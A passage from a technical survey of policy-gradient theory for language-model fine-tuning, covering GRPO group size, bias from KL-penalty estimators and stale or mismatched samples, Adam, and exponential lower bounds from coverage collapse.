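where c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, c₂ is the sampling noise with the ideal baseline, and c₃ is the cost of estimating the baseline.

If the number of responses per update is fixed at N = BG, the error becomes (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/G)/N, which is smallest at G = √(c₃/c₁). Larger groups leave too few prompts in the batch, while smaller groups make the baseline too noisy. The best group size does not depend on N or on the length of training. The theorem does not give a value for this size, because the proof specifies c₃ only up to a constant factor and both c₁ and c₃ are worst cases over all parameters.

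Adams and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their variance bound, V/G, has no counterpart to c₁ and so goes to zero as the group grows, even if each update uses only one prompt. They infer that doubling G cuts the number of updates to a quarter and so halves the total number of responses. This inference depends on a learning rate that does not adapt to the noise. With the best learning rate, the noise term under their variance assumption depends only on the product GT.

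Their experiment also contradicts the inference. Increasing the group size from 4 to 64 cut the number of updates by a factor of 7.1, not the factor of 256 that the formula predicts, and raised the total number of responses from 92,480 to 207,360. These figures may be unreliable, because two tables in the paper give 11,560 and 8,420 updates for what appears to be the same setting.

Zhou and colleagues tested their formula by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with N = 1,024. Groups of 32 gave the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most differences were not statistically significant with five runs per setting. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH problems, the best group size was 64 for N = 1,024 and N = 2,048, and 128 for N = 4,096. Each of these results comes from a single run, and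 accuracy often differs by about one percentage point between neighbouring group sizes. The experiments are compatible with a fixed best group size but do not establish one.

The evidence on the gradient itself is clearer. With 0.5-billion-parameter models on 500 arithmetic questions, groups of 8 gave an error close to that of the ideal baseline, and groups of 32 or 64 were almost indistinguishable from it.

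### From gradient error to the value gap

The error formula requires only bounded rewards. To turn it into a bound on the gap in expected reward, Zhou and colleagues need much stronger assumptions:

| Assumption | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Rewards are bounded | All results |
| For a given prompt, the squared length of ∇log π_θ is uncorrelated with the reward | Optimality of the mean-reward baseline |
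| Expected reward is L-smooth, and ∇log π_θ is bounded and continuous | Value gap and best group size |
| ‖∇J‖² ≥ 2μ·(value gap) for every θ, with one constant μ > 0 | Value gap and best group size |
| The learning rate is constant and below 1/(2L), or equals a/i at update i with a > 1/(2μ) | Value gap and best group size |
| The parameters lie in a closed, bounded set | Convergence to the set of maximisers |
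| The maximisers form a closed convex set with the same curvature throughout | Limiting distribution of the gap |
| The covariance of the gradient noise settles to a limit | Limiting distribution of the gap |
| The gradient's component towards the nearest maximiser is at least μ times the distance | Limiting distribution of the gap |

The inequality with μ is a Łojasiewicz inequality whose constant does not depend on the policy. Under this inequality, with a constant learning rate and a gradient error of at most M, the expected gap shrinks by a constant factor per update down to a floor of about LαM/(4μ). With a learning rate of a/i, the gap after n updates is of order 1/n. Because M appears in both bounds, the group size that minimises the gradient error also minimises the bound on the gap.

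Softmax policies do not satisfy this inequality over the full parameter space. In the two-response example without a penalty, the squared gradient divided by the gap is p²(1−p), which goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so no positive μ works, even near the optimum. The inequality would also imply linear convergence, which contradicts the 1/t lower bound of Mei and colleagues.

Restricting the parameters to a bounded set makes μ positive but tiny. If the log-odds stay between −10 and 10, μ is at most about 10⁻⁹, so the a/i schedule requires a first learning rate above 480 million. The algorithm also has no step that keeps the parameters inside the set.

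A supplement to the paper comes closer to GRPO as developers run it. It restores the division, repeated updates on a batch and the KL penalty. For rewards of 0 or 1, Zhou and colleagues state that the parameters approach the maximisers of

E[2 arcsin(√p)] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts. They give no rate. The result relies on the same inequality, which the paper states for the gradient of expected reward, whereas a proof for this objective would need it for the objective's own gradient.

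They also assume that p stays away from 0 and 1 on every prompt. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, this objective keeps rising as p approaches 1, so only a limit on the parameters can keep p away from 1.

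## Gradient estimators in training code and the bias they add

The O(1/√T) theorem assumes that the gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the objective's true gradient on average. Training code for language models often violates this assumption. Earlier sections showed that clipping and GRPO's division by the standard deviation bias the estimate. The usual ways of estimating the KL penalty can also bias it, as can sampling from a policy that differs slightly from the one the optimiser updates. Larger batches reduce the noise in the estimate but do not reduce its bias.

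### The theorem with a biased gradient

Suppose the gradient estimate at step t averages to ∇J(θ_t) + b_t, where the bias b_t has norm at most b. The other assumptions stay the same, and α is at most 1/L. The smoothness inequality then implies that one step raises J on average by at least

α⟨∇J, ∇J + b_t⟩ − (α/2)‖∇J + b_t‖² − Lα²σ²/2

The first two terms add up to (α/2)(‖∇J‖² − ‖b_t‖²), so the inequality guarantees progress only while the gradient is longer than the bias. Adding up all T steps, as in the unbiased proof, gives

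(1/T) Σ_t E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(αT) + Lασ² + b²

With the best learning rate, the first two terms shrink as 1/√T. The third stays at b² however long training runs.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020) prove this bound in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* and show that the floor is tight. If the bias is a constant vector of norm b, noise-free updates stop where the true gradient cancels it, so the gradient norm there is b. They also allow part of the bias to shrink with the gradient, so that ‖b_t‖² ≤ m‖∇J‖² + ζ² with m below 1. The floor is then ζ²/(1−m), so a purely proportional bias (ζ = 0) slows training but leaves no floor.

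A floor on the gradient norm can allow a very large value gap. Under a Łojasiewicz inequality ‖∇J‖² ≥ 2μ·(value gap), the floor on the gap is b²/(2μ), and μ is βp_min² for J_β with a tabular policy. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, a bias of 0.001 gives a floor of about 30, which is uninformative because no policy has a gap above 0.78. Without such an inequality, the parameters can diverge. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example in which the objective has slope 1 away from its peak and the bias has size 2 in the wrong direction, so every step moves further from the peak even though the gradient norm never exceeds the floor.

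### Three estimators of the KL penalty

Code estimates the KL penalty from the probabilities that π_θ and π_ref give to each sampled response. Three estimators are common:

- k1 = log(π_θ/π_ref)
- k2 = k1²/2
- k3 = π_ref/π_θ − 1 + k1

k1 and k3 both average to the reverse KL over responses sampled from π_θ, k3 because π_ref/π_θ averages to 1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it is usually less noisy when the two policies are close. The average of k2 only approximates the reverse KL.

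A good estimate of the penalty need not have a good gradient. Write s for ∇log π_θ(y), which averages to zero. For any estimator k, the product rule gives

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k·s]

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so code that puts k in the loss computes only the first term. The three estimators then give:

- ∇k1 = s, which averages to zero. The penalty adds noise and no pull towards the reference.
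- ∇k2 = k1·s, which averages to the gradient of the reverse KL.
- ∇k3 = (1 − π_ref/π_θ)·s. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the rest averages to −Σ_y π_ref(y)∇log π_θ(y), the gradient of the forward KL.

Subtracting k from the reward instead gives only the second term, E[k·s]. For k1 this is the whole reverse-KL gradient, so the usual PPO penalty is correct. For k3 it is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, which can push the policy away from the reference. In the two-response example, when the good response has probability 0.99, the derivatives of the reverse and forward KL with respect to the log-odds are 0.07 and 0.89, so the penalty pushes the log-odds further up with strength 0.82β.

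Tang and Munos (2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*) derive all three results for the loss, although they call KL(π_ref‖π_θ) the reverse KL. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*) reach the same results and recommend either k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*) add that putting k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, because the two forward-KL terms cancel.

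GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so its penalty is the forward KL if whole responses are the actions and each batch gets one update. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, and without GRPO's normalisation, the bias at π* is 0.09, equal to the derivative of J_β at the start of training. Exact updates stop at the forward-KL optimum, where J_β is 0.039 below its maximum. So the PPO-Clip theorem for the forward KL, although it assumes exact gradients, describes GRPO's penalty better than the theorem for the reverse KL does.

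With sampled gradients, k3 causes a second problem. The table gives the number that multiplies s for one response:

| π_θ/π_ref | k1 in reward or k2 in loss | k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −9 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | −999 |

With k3 in the loss, the multiplier on ∇log π_θ(y) levels off when the policy strongly favours a response and becomes very large when the policy gives a response almost no probability. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* points out that the variance of this multiplier is the chi-square divergence of π_ref from π_θ. A response with policy probability p contributes about π_ref(y)²/p to that variance, which grows without limit as p goes to zero. The proof of bounded variance for a softmax table relied on p(log p)² going to zero, so it does not extend to k3 in the loss. With this penalty, the O(1/√T) theorem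 has no finite σ² unless something keeps the probabilities away from zero.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The equivalence between k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss holds when a whole response is one action. Code usually computes the loss token by token, and this changes the gradient. Let s_t and k1_t be the values of s and k1 for token t. The gradient of the reverse KL over whole responses is

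E[Σ_t s_t·k1_t] + E[Σ_t s_t·Σ_{u>t} k1_u]

Summing k2 over tokens in the loss gives only the first part of the gradient and omits the second, which accounts for how an early token changes the divergence at later positions. Suppose the policy and the reference each choose A or B as the first token, with probability 1/2 for each. Their distributions over later tokens are identical after A and have divergence K after B. The true derivative of the total divergence with respect to the log-odds of B is K/4, but the token-level loss gives zero.

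The token-level k3 loss gives the gradient of the forward KL at each position, averaged over partial responses from π_θ. A forward KL over whole responses would average over partial responses from π_ref instead. Tang and Munos conclude that the k3 loss does not match the gradient of any standard divergence between the two models. Subtracting k1 from the reward avoids this problem, as long as each token's update includes the penalties on later tokens.

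An unbiased gradient estimate can still be noisy. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces the noise by replacing the sampled log-ratio at each position with its exact average over the vocabulary. This made training more stable in the paper's experiments on controlling the sentiment of generated text.

### Experiments with the estimators

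Tang and Munos tested the estimators on a table of 100 actions. With the correct gradient, the final policy came closer to π* as the number of samples per update grew. With k3 in the loss, the distance to π* levelled off, because the policy was converging to the forward-KL optimum instead.

The difference was harder to see in a language model that stayed close to its reference. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics with β = 0.001, both gradients gave similar reward for a given divergence. Tang and Munos suggest that this is because the two KL divergences are nearly equal when the model is close to its reference. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the smaller model starts much further from its target. Token-level k3 reduced the reverse KL only slightly, and the whole-response gradient reduced it faster than any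 token-level loss.

In theory, putting k1 in the loss gives the same average update as no penalty but adds noise proportional to β. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* reports matching results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.5, where the training curves with and without the term were nearly indistinguishable. Shah and colleagues trained larger Qwen and Llama models and found that the term made some runs unstable. They also report that putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried.

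They found k3 in the loss stable but less effective than k1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 16% and 4%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of bias, because the two penalties have different strengths at the same β and only k1 in the reward accounts for later tokens.

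### Samples from an older policy

Large training systems generate responses and update the model at the same time, so the optimiser often receives responses from an older policy, which biases the gradient estimate. In principle, an importance weight for the whole response removes this bias, but the weight can be very large. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the older policy did, the weight is about 21,000. Most code therefore uses a separate weight for each token. This corrects for the change in how the policy chooses the next token, but not for the change in the distribution of the partial responses before it or the tokens after it.

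The KL penalty also needs a weight. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO omits it, and they propose multiplying k3 by w = π_θ/π_old, where π_old is the sampling policy. At a given partial response, w·k3 averages to the reverse KL for every θ, so differentiating the product gives the correct token-level gradient. The correction works even when the two policies are identical and w equals 1, because the gradient of w supplies the missing term E[k·s]. Code that treats w as a constant loses this term. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with the weighted form. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that k2 in the loss also becomes biased on old samples, though generally less than k1 or k3.

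A fixed delay between sampling and updating need not leave a floor in the convergence bound, because the bias it adds can shrink with the step size α. For a tabular policy with whole responses as actions, rewards between 0 and 1, no KL penalty and no importance weights, one REINFORCE update moves the parameters by at most √2·α, and the bias is at most the distance they have moved since sampling. If responses are τ updates old and the optimiser uses each batch once, staleness adds at most 2α²τ² to the bound on the average squared gradient norm. With α proportional to 1/√T, this term shrinks as 1/T, faster than the noise term. The bias from k3, by contrast, does not depend on α.

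The PPO bounds of Döring and colleagues and of Su and colleagues cover reused batches. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that penalises the reverse KL to the sampling policy instead of to a fixed reference. In each round, the method fits the model to fresh responses and then updates the sampling policy. After O(log(N/ε)) rounds, a single response from the final model has an expected reward within ε of that of the best of N responses from the initial model. Without the penalty, the bound is larger by a factor of the response length.

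The theorem assumes rewards of 0 or 1, a limit on how far each token's probability can move in a round, and an accurate fit in every round. It counts rounds rather than gradient steps, so it does not bound how long the fitting takes.

A penalty with a biased gradient can still stabilize training on stale data. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and β = 0.005. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable where runs without a penalty were unstable.

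### Different probabilities in the sampling and training software

Even with no delay, the sampling policy usually differs from the policy in the gradient formula. One program generates responses quickly, and another computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order additions differently. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because a tiny difference can change which subnetworks a token uses.

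Most tokens show almost no mismatch, but a few show a lot. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the gap in log-probability between training and inference for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average gap was small, but the largest in a batch could be close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when the software gave identical probabilities in training and inference.

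Marek and Ryabinin explain why such small errors matter. Let q be the sampling program's next-token distribution, R the reward and s̄ the average of s under q. The average update at a given partial response is

E_q[R·s] = E_q[R]·s̄ + Cov_q(R, s)

The covariance contains the information about which tokens lead to high reward. The other term, called drift, pulls the trained model towards the sampling program's version of it. For a tabular softmax policy, s̄ is q − π_θ. Drift would be harmless if q were fixed, but the sampling program receives the new weights after every update, so q changes too and the error can accumulate. Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because the average advantage at a particular partial response is generally not zero.

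We can infer little about drift from the theorem's gradient bound. If the reward is constant and there is no KL penalty, for example, the objective is flat and every policy has zero gradient. The model can still drift far from its starting point, and the bound holds throughout.

Importance weights remove drift in theory, but the rare large gaps make them noisy. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in a trained mixture-of-experts model. With exact token weights, their bound on the gradient's mean squared error was more than twenty times what it would be if every weight were 1. Practitioners therefore commonly cap large weights or drop the tokens that have them, which brings back some bias.

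Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of 1 + λ(1−p), where p is the token's probability in the training program and λ is a constant. The cap is tighter for tokens the model is confident about, where a real disagreement changes the ratio little. Training with this cap gave the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three models. Their theorem bounds the bias and variance of a single gradient estimate. Such bounds could supply b and σ² for the general theorem, but only for an objective that keeps the sampled partial responses fixed.

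Marek and Ryabinin propose subtracting s̄ directly, which they call score centering. This cancels drift without multiplying anything by a large weight. To save memory, they record only the sampling program's 128 highest next-token probabilities and approximate the rest. They found that this worked as well as the exact correction in models from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues, however, found that estimating s̄ from extra sampled tokens gave higher final scores than this approximation in every comparison, although their mathematics comparisons used one run per setting.

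Other corrections reduce the mismatch itself:

- *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends a 16-bit number format with finer rounding than the usual BF16.
- Routing replay, which *FP8-RL* (2026) describes, makes the training program use the same subnetworks as the sampling program did.
- *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) fixes the order of the additions, and obtained identical probabilities for every token from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

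Importance weights make the gradient correct for the training program's version of the policy, but users receive responses from the sampling program, and the best parameters for one may not be the best for the other. Making the two programs compute identical probabilities removes this problem, but it slows them down, because code with a fixed order of operations uses the hardware less efficiently.

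### Adam

Nearly all the theorems so far describe updates of the form θ + αg, but language-model training normally uses Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by αm/√v, with a small constant added to the denominator. Multiplying the whole objective by 10 therefore leaves the steps almost unchanged. With exact gradients, each parameter moves by about α per step even when the gradient is small, so the condition α ≤ 1/L loses its usual meaning.

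If v changes slowly, Adam acts like gradient ascent with a separate learning rate for each parameter. Since these rates are all positive, exact updates still stop only at the stationary points of the objective. If v changes rapidly, the average step can point in the wrong direction. Suppose a gradient is +10 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, as might happen when correct responses are rare. Its average is +0.1. If m and v depended only on the latest gradient, each step would be +α or −α, and the average step would be −0.8α. Adam's usual long averages make this effect much smaller, but they also mix in gradients computed at earlier parameter values.

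Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, prove that Adagrad and RMSProp can converge with biased gradients. Adagrad divides each gradient by the square root of accumulated squared gradients, and RMSProp is essentially Adam without the averaging of gradients in m. If the bias is controlled, both reach stationary points of smooth non-concave objectives at rates similar to those for unbiased gradients. However, if the gradient of the KL penalty is wrong, these methods still move towards the wrong policy.

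## An exponential lower bound with a fixed reference model

Exact gradients remove the bias and noise discussed in the previous section, but they do not guarantee fast training. A policy can be nearly stationary but far from optimal, and gradient ascent can spend a very long time near such a policy.

In the two-response example without a KL penalty and with one logit per response, the gradient norm is √2·p(1−p), where p is the probability of the good response. At p = 0.0001 the policy almost always gives the bad response, but the norm is only 0.00014. With L = Δ = σ = 1, the O(1/√T) theorem's bound on the norm takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ steps to fall to that value.

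Gradient ascent eventually leaves such a policy. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the starting probability of the best response, which suggests that training should be fast if the base model often gives that response. Huang and colleagues prove that training can still be slow in this case when there are more than two responses.

### Prompts whose rewards hardly vary

In the two-response example, p(1−p) is also the variance of the reward, so the gradient is small exactly when the rewards hardly vary. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a version of this for any network that ends in a softmax. Let s be the standard deviation of the reward for a prompt, H the response length and Γ a bound on how strongly the parameters affect the logits. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the expected reward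 on that prompt has norm at most

6HΓ·s^(2/3)

A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. Subtracting the mean reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the log-probability gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the norm of the expected gradient is at most Γ√H·s. For 1,000 tokens and s = 0.01, the bound is 0.32Γ instead of 278Γ. Neither bound depends on the mean reward, so a prompt contributes almost nothing to the gradient if all its likely responses earn the same poor reward.

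Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation tasks, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the tasks had many prompts with low rewards that barely varied. On one of them, NarrativeQA, PPO reached a training reward of 0.101 on its own and 0.537 after supervised training on example answers. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the entropy bonus did not help. After a shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase.

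PPO might also have failed on these tasks because it rarely sampled a good answer. To test this, Razin and colleagues used classification problems with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning still could not reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. Both methods used Adam, which rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a low-variance prompt still contributes little relative to the others.

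*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to the KL-regularised objective. When training starts at the reference model and follows exact gradients with very small steps, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is the initial reward variance averaged over prompts. Higher derivatives of the objective are also small when v is small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. The bound is far from tight in the two-response example, where the time grows as 1/v.

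A reward model can therefore rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy very slowly, because ranking accuracy does not measure how much the rewards differ. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model with higher variance sometimes led to better results than the true reward.

### How the best response loses probability

In the results above, training is slow because the starting policy is poor or its rewards barely vary. The example that Huang and colleagues construct has neither problem. It has a single prompt and a softmax table with one logit per response. For a target error ε of at most 1/64, the responses are:

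| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second-best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε others | 0 | 1/2 in total, shared equally |

Huang and colleagues measure a policy's coverage as one divided by the probability of an optimal response, averaged over prompts, so smaller values are better. The base model's coverage here is 6. Drawing 26 responses from it and keeping the one with the highest reward gives an optimal response more than 99% of the time.

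Gradient ascent does much worse. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to a response's logit is the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At the start, the average reward is about 1/2. The rewards of the best and second-best responses exceed it by nearly the same amount, but the second-best response is twice as likely, so its logit rises about twice as fast. Each zero-reward response is so unlikely that its logit barely moves.

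For very small ε and small steps, the path has a simple form. Let p and q be the probabilities of the best and second-best responses, and b the total probability of the others. Without a penalty, b/p − b/q keeps its initial value of 3/2 until b is comparable to ε. As b shrinks, b/q goes to zero, so p approaches 2b/3:

| Others, b | Second-best, q | Best, p | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
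| 0.3 | 0.553 | 0.147 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.838 | 0.062 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.983 | 0.0066 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.00067 | 0.999 |

Training removes the best response along with the worthless ones, even though the expected reward rises at every step. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

The collapse continues after b falls below ε. The second-best response then earns almost exactly the average reward, and the best response earns about 3ε more than average. Since p is close to 2b/3, the best response's logit rises by only about 3αεp ≈ 2αεb per step, while the second-best's rises by about αb, so the ratio p/q keeps falling. It starts to rise only after the best response's small advantage has built up over a very long time.

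To come within ε of the maximum reward, the policy must make the best response at least as likely as the second-best. Without a penalty, a policy that gives the best response a small probability p needs about 1/(6αεp) further steps to recover.

### The bound

Theorem 2.1 of Huang and colleagues covers exact gradients, any learning rate α up to 1/5 and any penalty weight β, including zero. Suppose the policy is within ε of the maximum reward from step T onward. Then at some earlier step its coverage was between e^(1/(4√ε))/7 and 3e^(1/(4√ε)), and

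T ≥ e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630α√ε)

Without the penalty, the bound is stronger:

T ≥ (2/(315α))·e^(1/(16ε))

At α = 0.2, these give:

| Target ε | Worst coverage, at least | Steps with any penalty, at least | Steps with no penalty, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 388 | 681 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 10¹⁰ | 5.7 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁷⁰ |

The first row is uninformative because coverage is already 6 at the start. However, the theorem's constants are conservative. Integrating the same equations for small ε and no penalty gives a lowest probability of roughly e^(−0.4/ε) for the best response, whereas the proof uses e^(−1/(16ε)).

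Huang and colleagues note that earlier lower bounds either grew with the base model's coverage or relied on another difficulty, such as noise, interference between parameters, or decisions over many steps. Here the coverage starts at 6 for every ε, the gradients are exact, each response has its own parameter, and there is only one decision.

The shortfall in reward is small, though, because a policy that always gives the second-best response is only 3ε below the maximum. Early in training, b is about 1/(αt) after t steps, so with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.2 the expected reward reaches 0.996 after about 5,000 steps. Going from 0.996 to 0.999 then takes exponential time.

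Huang and colleagues also ran a version with a larger gap. One response had a reward of 1, one had 0.8 and 100 had 0, and the base model gave the best response with probability 1/16. They used exact gradients, a KL penalty with β of about 0.042 and a learning rate of α = 1, the best of the three they tried. The expected reward plateaued for a long time and first reached 0.99 at step 7,364. This is slow for a problem with 102 responses, but a single example does not show exponential growth.

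### Why the KL penalty does not prevent the collapse

The penalty pulls the policy towards the base model, which gives the best response one time in six. Only a strong penalty would preserve that probability, but it would also prevent the policy from reaching the target.

For a gap of at most ε, the best response needs a probability of at least 2/3, which leaves at most 1/3 for the second-best. The best must therefore be at least twice as likely as the second-best, whereas under the base model it is half as likely. The optimal regularised policy multiplies the base model's ratio by e^(3ε/β), which has to be at least 4. This requires

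β ≤ 3ε/log 4 ≈ 2.16ε

With a larger β, gradient ascent cannot stay within ε of the maximum reward. At β = 1, for example, the optimal regularised policy gives the best response only 24% of the time and has an expected reward of about 0.73.

A penalty weak enough to meet this condition does little to counter the collapse. At ε = 0.0001, the largest allowed β is about 0.0002. Once the best response has fallen to a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the penalty adds about 0.005 to its penalised reward, which is more than the response's reward advantage of 0.0003. But the gradient multiplies this 0.005 by the response's probability, so the penalty contributes only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ to the derivative.

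The penalty may still shorten the collapse, so the bound that allows for this has 1/√ε in the exponent instead of 1/ε. When the best response's probability has fallen by a factor of e^ℓ, the penalty adds about βℓ to its penalised reward. As ℓ grows, this effect accumulates to about βℓ²/2, and the collapse ends when the total is of order 1. With β proportional to ε, that happens when ℓ is of order 1/√ε.

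Huang and colleagues propose moving the reference along with the policy, which allows a much larger β at each stage.

### Why the O(1/√T) theorem still holds

With exact gradients, the general theorem bounds the average squared gradient norm by 2Δ/(αT). In the example with ε = 0.001, α = 0.2 and no penalty, Δ is about 0.5, so the root-mean-square norm over the first million steps is at most 0.0022. After the last of them, the norm is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, well below this bound, but the expected reward is still about 0.003 short of the maximum, three times the target of 0.001.

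The Łojasiewicz inequality for softmax policies doesn't help either, because it bounds the gap by the gradient norm divided by the probability of the best response. That probability is then about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound is above 1, and no policy can have a gap that large. The convergence proofs for softmax tables remain correct, but Mei and colleagues guarantee that the best action never becomes less likely than at the start only if the initial policy is uniform, and here the base model prefers the second-best response.

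### Problems with several steps

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove an even larger lower bound for tasks with a sequence of decisions. Their policy is a softmax table with at most three actions per state and no KL penalty. It starts uniform, the gradients are exact, and training gives every state the same chance of being the starting point. With |S| states and discount factor γ, some tasks require at least

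(c₁/α)·|S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates to bring the average value gap down to 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the effective number of steps, 1/(1−γ).

The task is a chain of states in which each state's best action has a higher return than the alternatives only once the policy acts well in earlier states. Until those states have converged, gradient ascent keeps lowering the action's probability. By the time the action becomes worthwhile, its probability is so small that raising it again takes far longer than the earlier states took to converge. The number of updates a state needs is at least about the number needed two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes a million updates, the state two places later takes at least a billion, and the one two places after that takes at least about 30 trillion.

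In both constructions, the best choice loses probability before it recovers. Huang and colleagues' construction needs only one decision, but the time to reach the target accuracy ε becomes exponential only as ε shrinks. In the chain, reaching even a gap of 0.07 can take an impractically long time.

A similar delay could conceivably occur in long reasoning, where the first words of a good method may lead to wrong answers until the model can carry out the rest. But the chain is not a model of text generation, because its states can be reached by several routes, while a partial response has only one history. Language-model training also starts at prompts instead of at every partial response. The theorem also requires the number of states to grow as (1−γ)^(−6), and Li and colleagues do not give values for the constants because they consider them uninformative.

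### How far the constructions apply to language models

Huang and colleagues prove that good initial coverage and a KL penalty are not enough to guarantee efficient convergence. Their theorem doesn't establish how often collapse occurs. They expect it to persist in practice, with noisy gradients and more complicated networks, because their example is so simple. There are also reasons to expect collapse to be less common in practice.

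Many training runs use rewards of only 0 and 1. Suppose each response has its own logit, the gradients are exact and α is at most 1/L. Then, for each prompt, J_β never falls below its initial value, which is the base model's expected reward. Since the penalty only lowers J_β, the expected reward never falls below that value either. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is the probability of a correct response, so coverage never becomes worse than the base model's. This argument does not apply to the construction, which includes a response with a reward just below the maximum. Learned reward models and scores that combine several criteria can assign such rewards.

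The convergence rate also depends on the optimiser. An idealised version of Adam moves every logit by α in the direction of its gradient's sign. In the example without a penalty, the logits of the best and second-best responses first rise at the same rate, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change. Once the average reward exceeds 1 − 3ε, the second-best response's logit starts to fall. At ε = 0.001 and α = 0.2, the average reward is within ε of its maximum after about 23 steps. However, a network does not have a separate parameter for each response, so this calculation does not show that Adam prevents collapse in a language model. Razin and colleagues' experiments with Adam show that other kinds of stalling remain.

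Researchers often test real models for lost coverage by measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. At large k, most differences in pass@k come from prompts on which correct responses are rare. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that training with automatically checked rewards can raise pass@1 but leave pass@k below the base model's at large k, and Wu and colleagues found in the same year that it can reduce access to some correct solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the loss should occur mainly on prompts that the base model usually fails but can solve given many attempts.

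If these losses are real, the mechanism in Theorem 2.1 cannot fully explain them, because a softmax table trained on exact gradients with rewards of 0 and 1 cannot lose coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* attributes the loss to sampling. In its simplified model with two modes of response, training can settle on the wrong mode before any batch contains a rare correct response.

Shared parameters are another possible cause. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as reweighting a set of solution strategies that all prompts share. It proves that once the strategies have specialised, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt. If the success rate falls on the hardest prompts, the base model's pass@k must exceed the trained model's at large enough k.

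*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a mechanism closer to the one in Theorem 2.1. A flawed chain of reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, so its average reward lies between 0 and 1, and training can reinforce it and make the correct chain less likely. The paper proves that training can then converge to a poor local optimum. In its example, this happens only when the base model chooses the correct step too rarely, whereas Theorem 2.1 allows a base model with good coverage.

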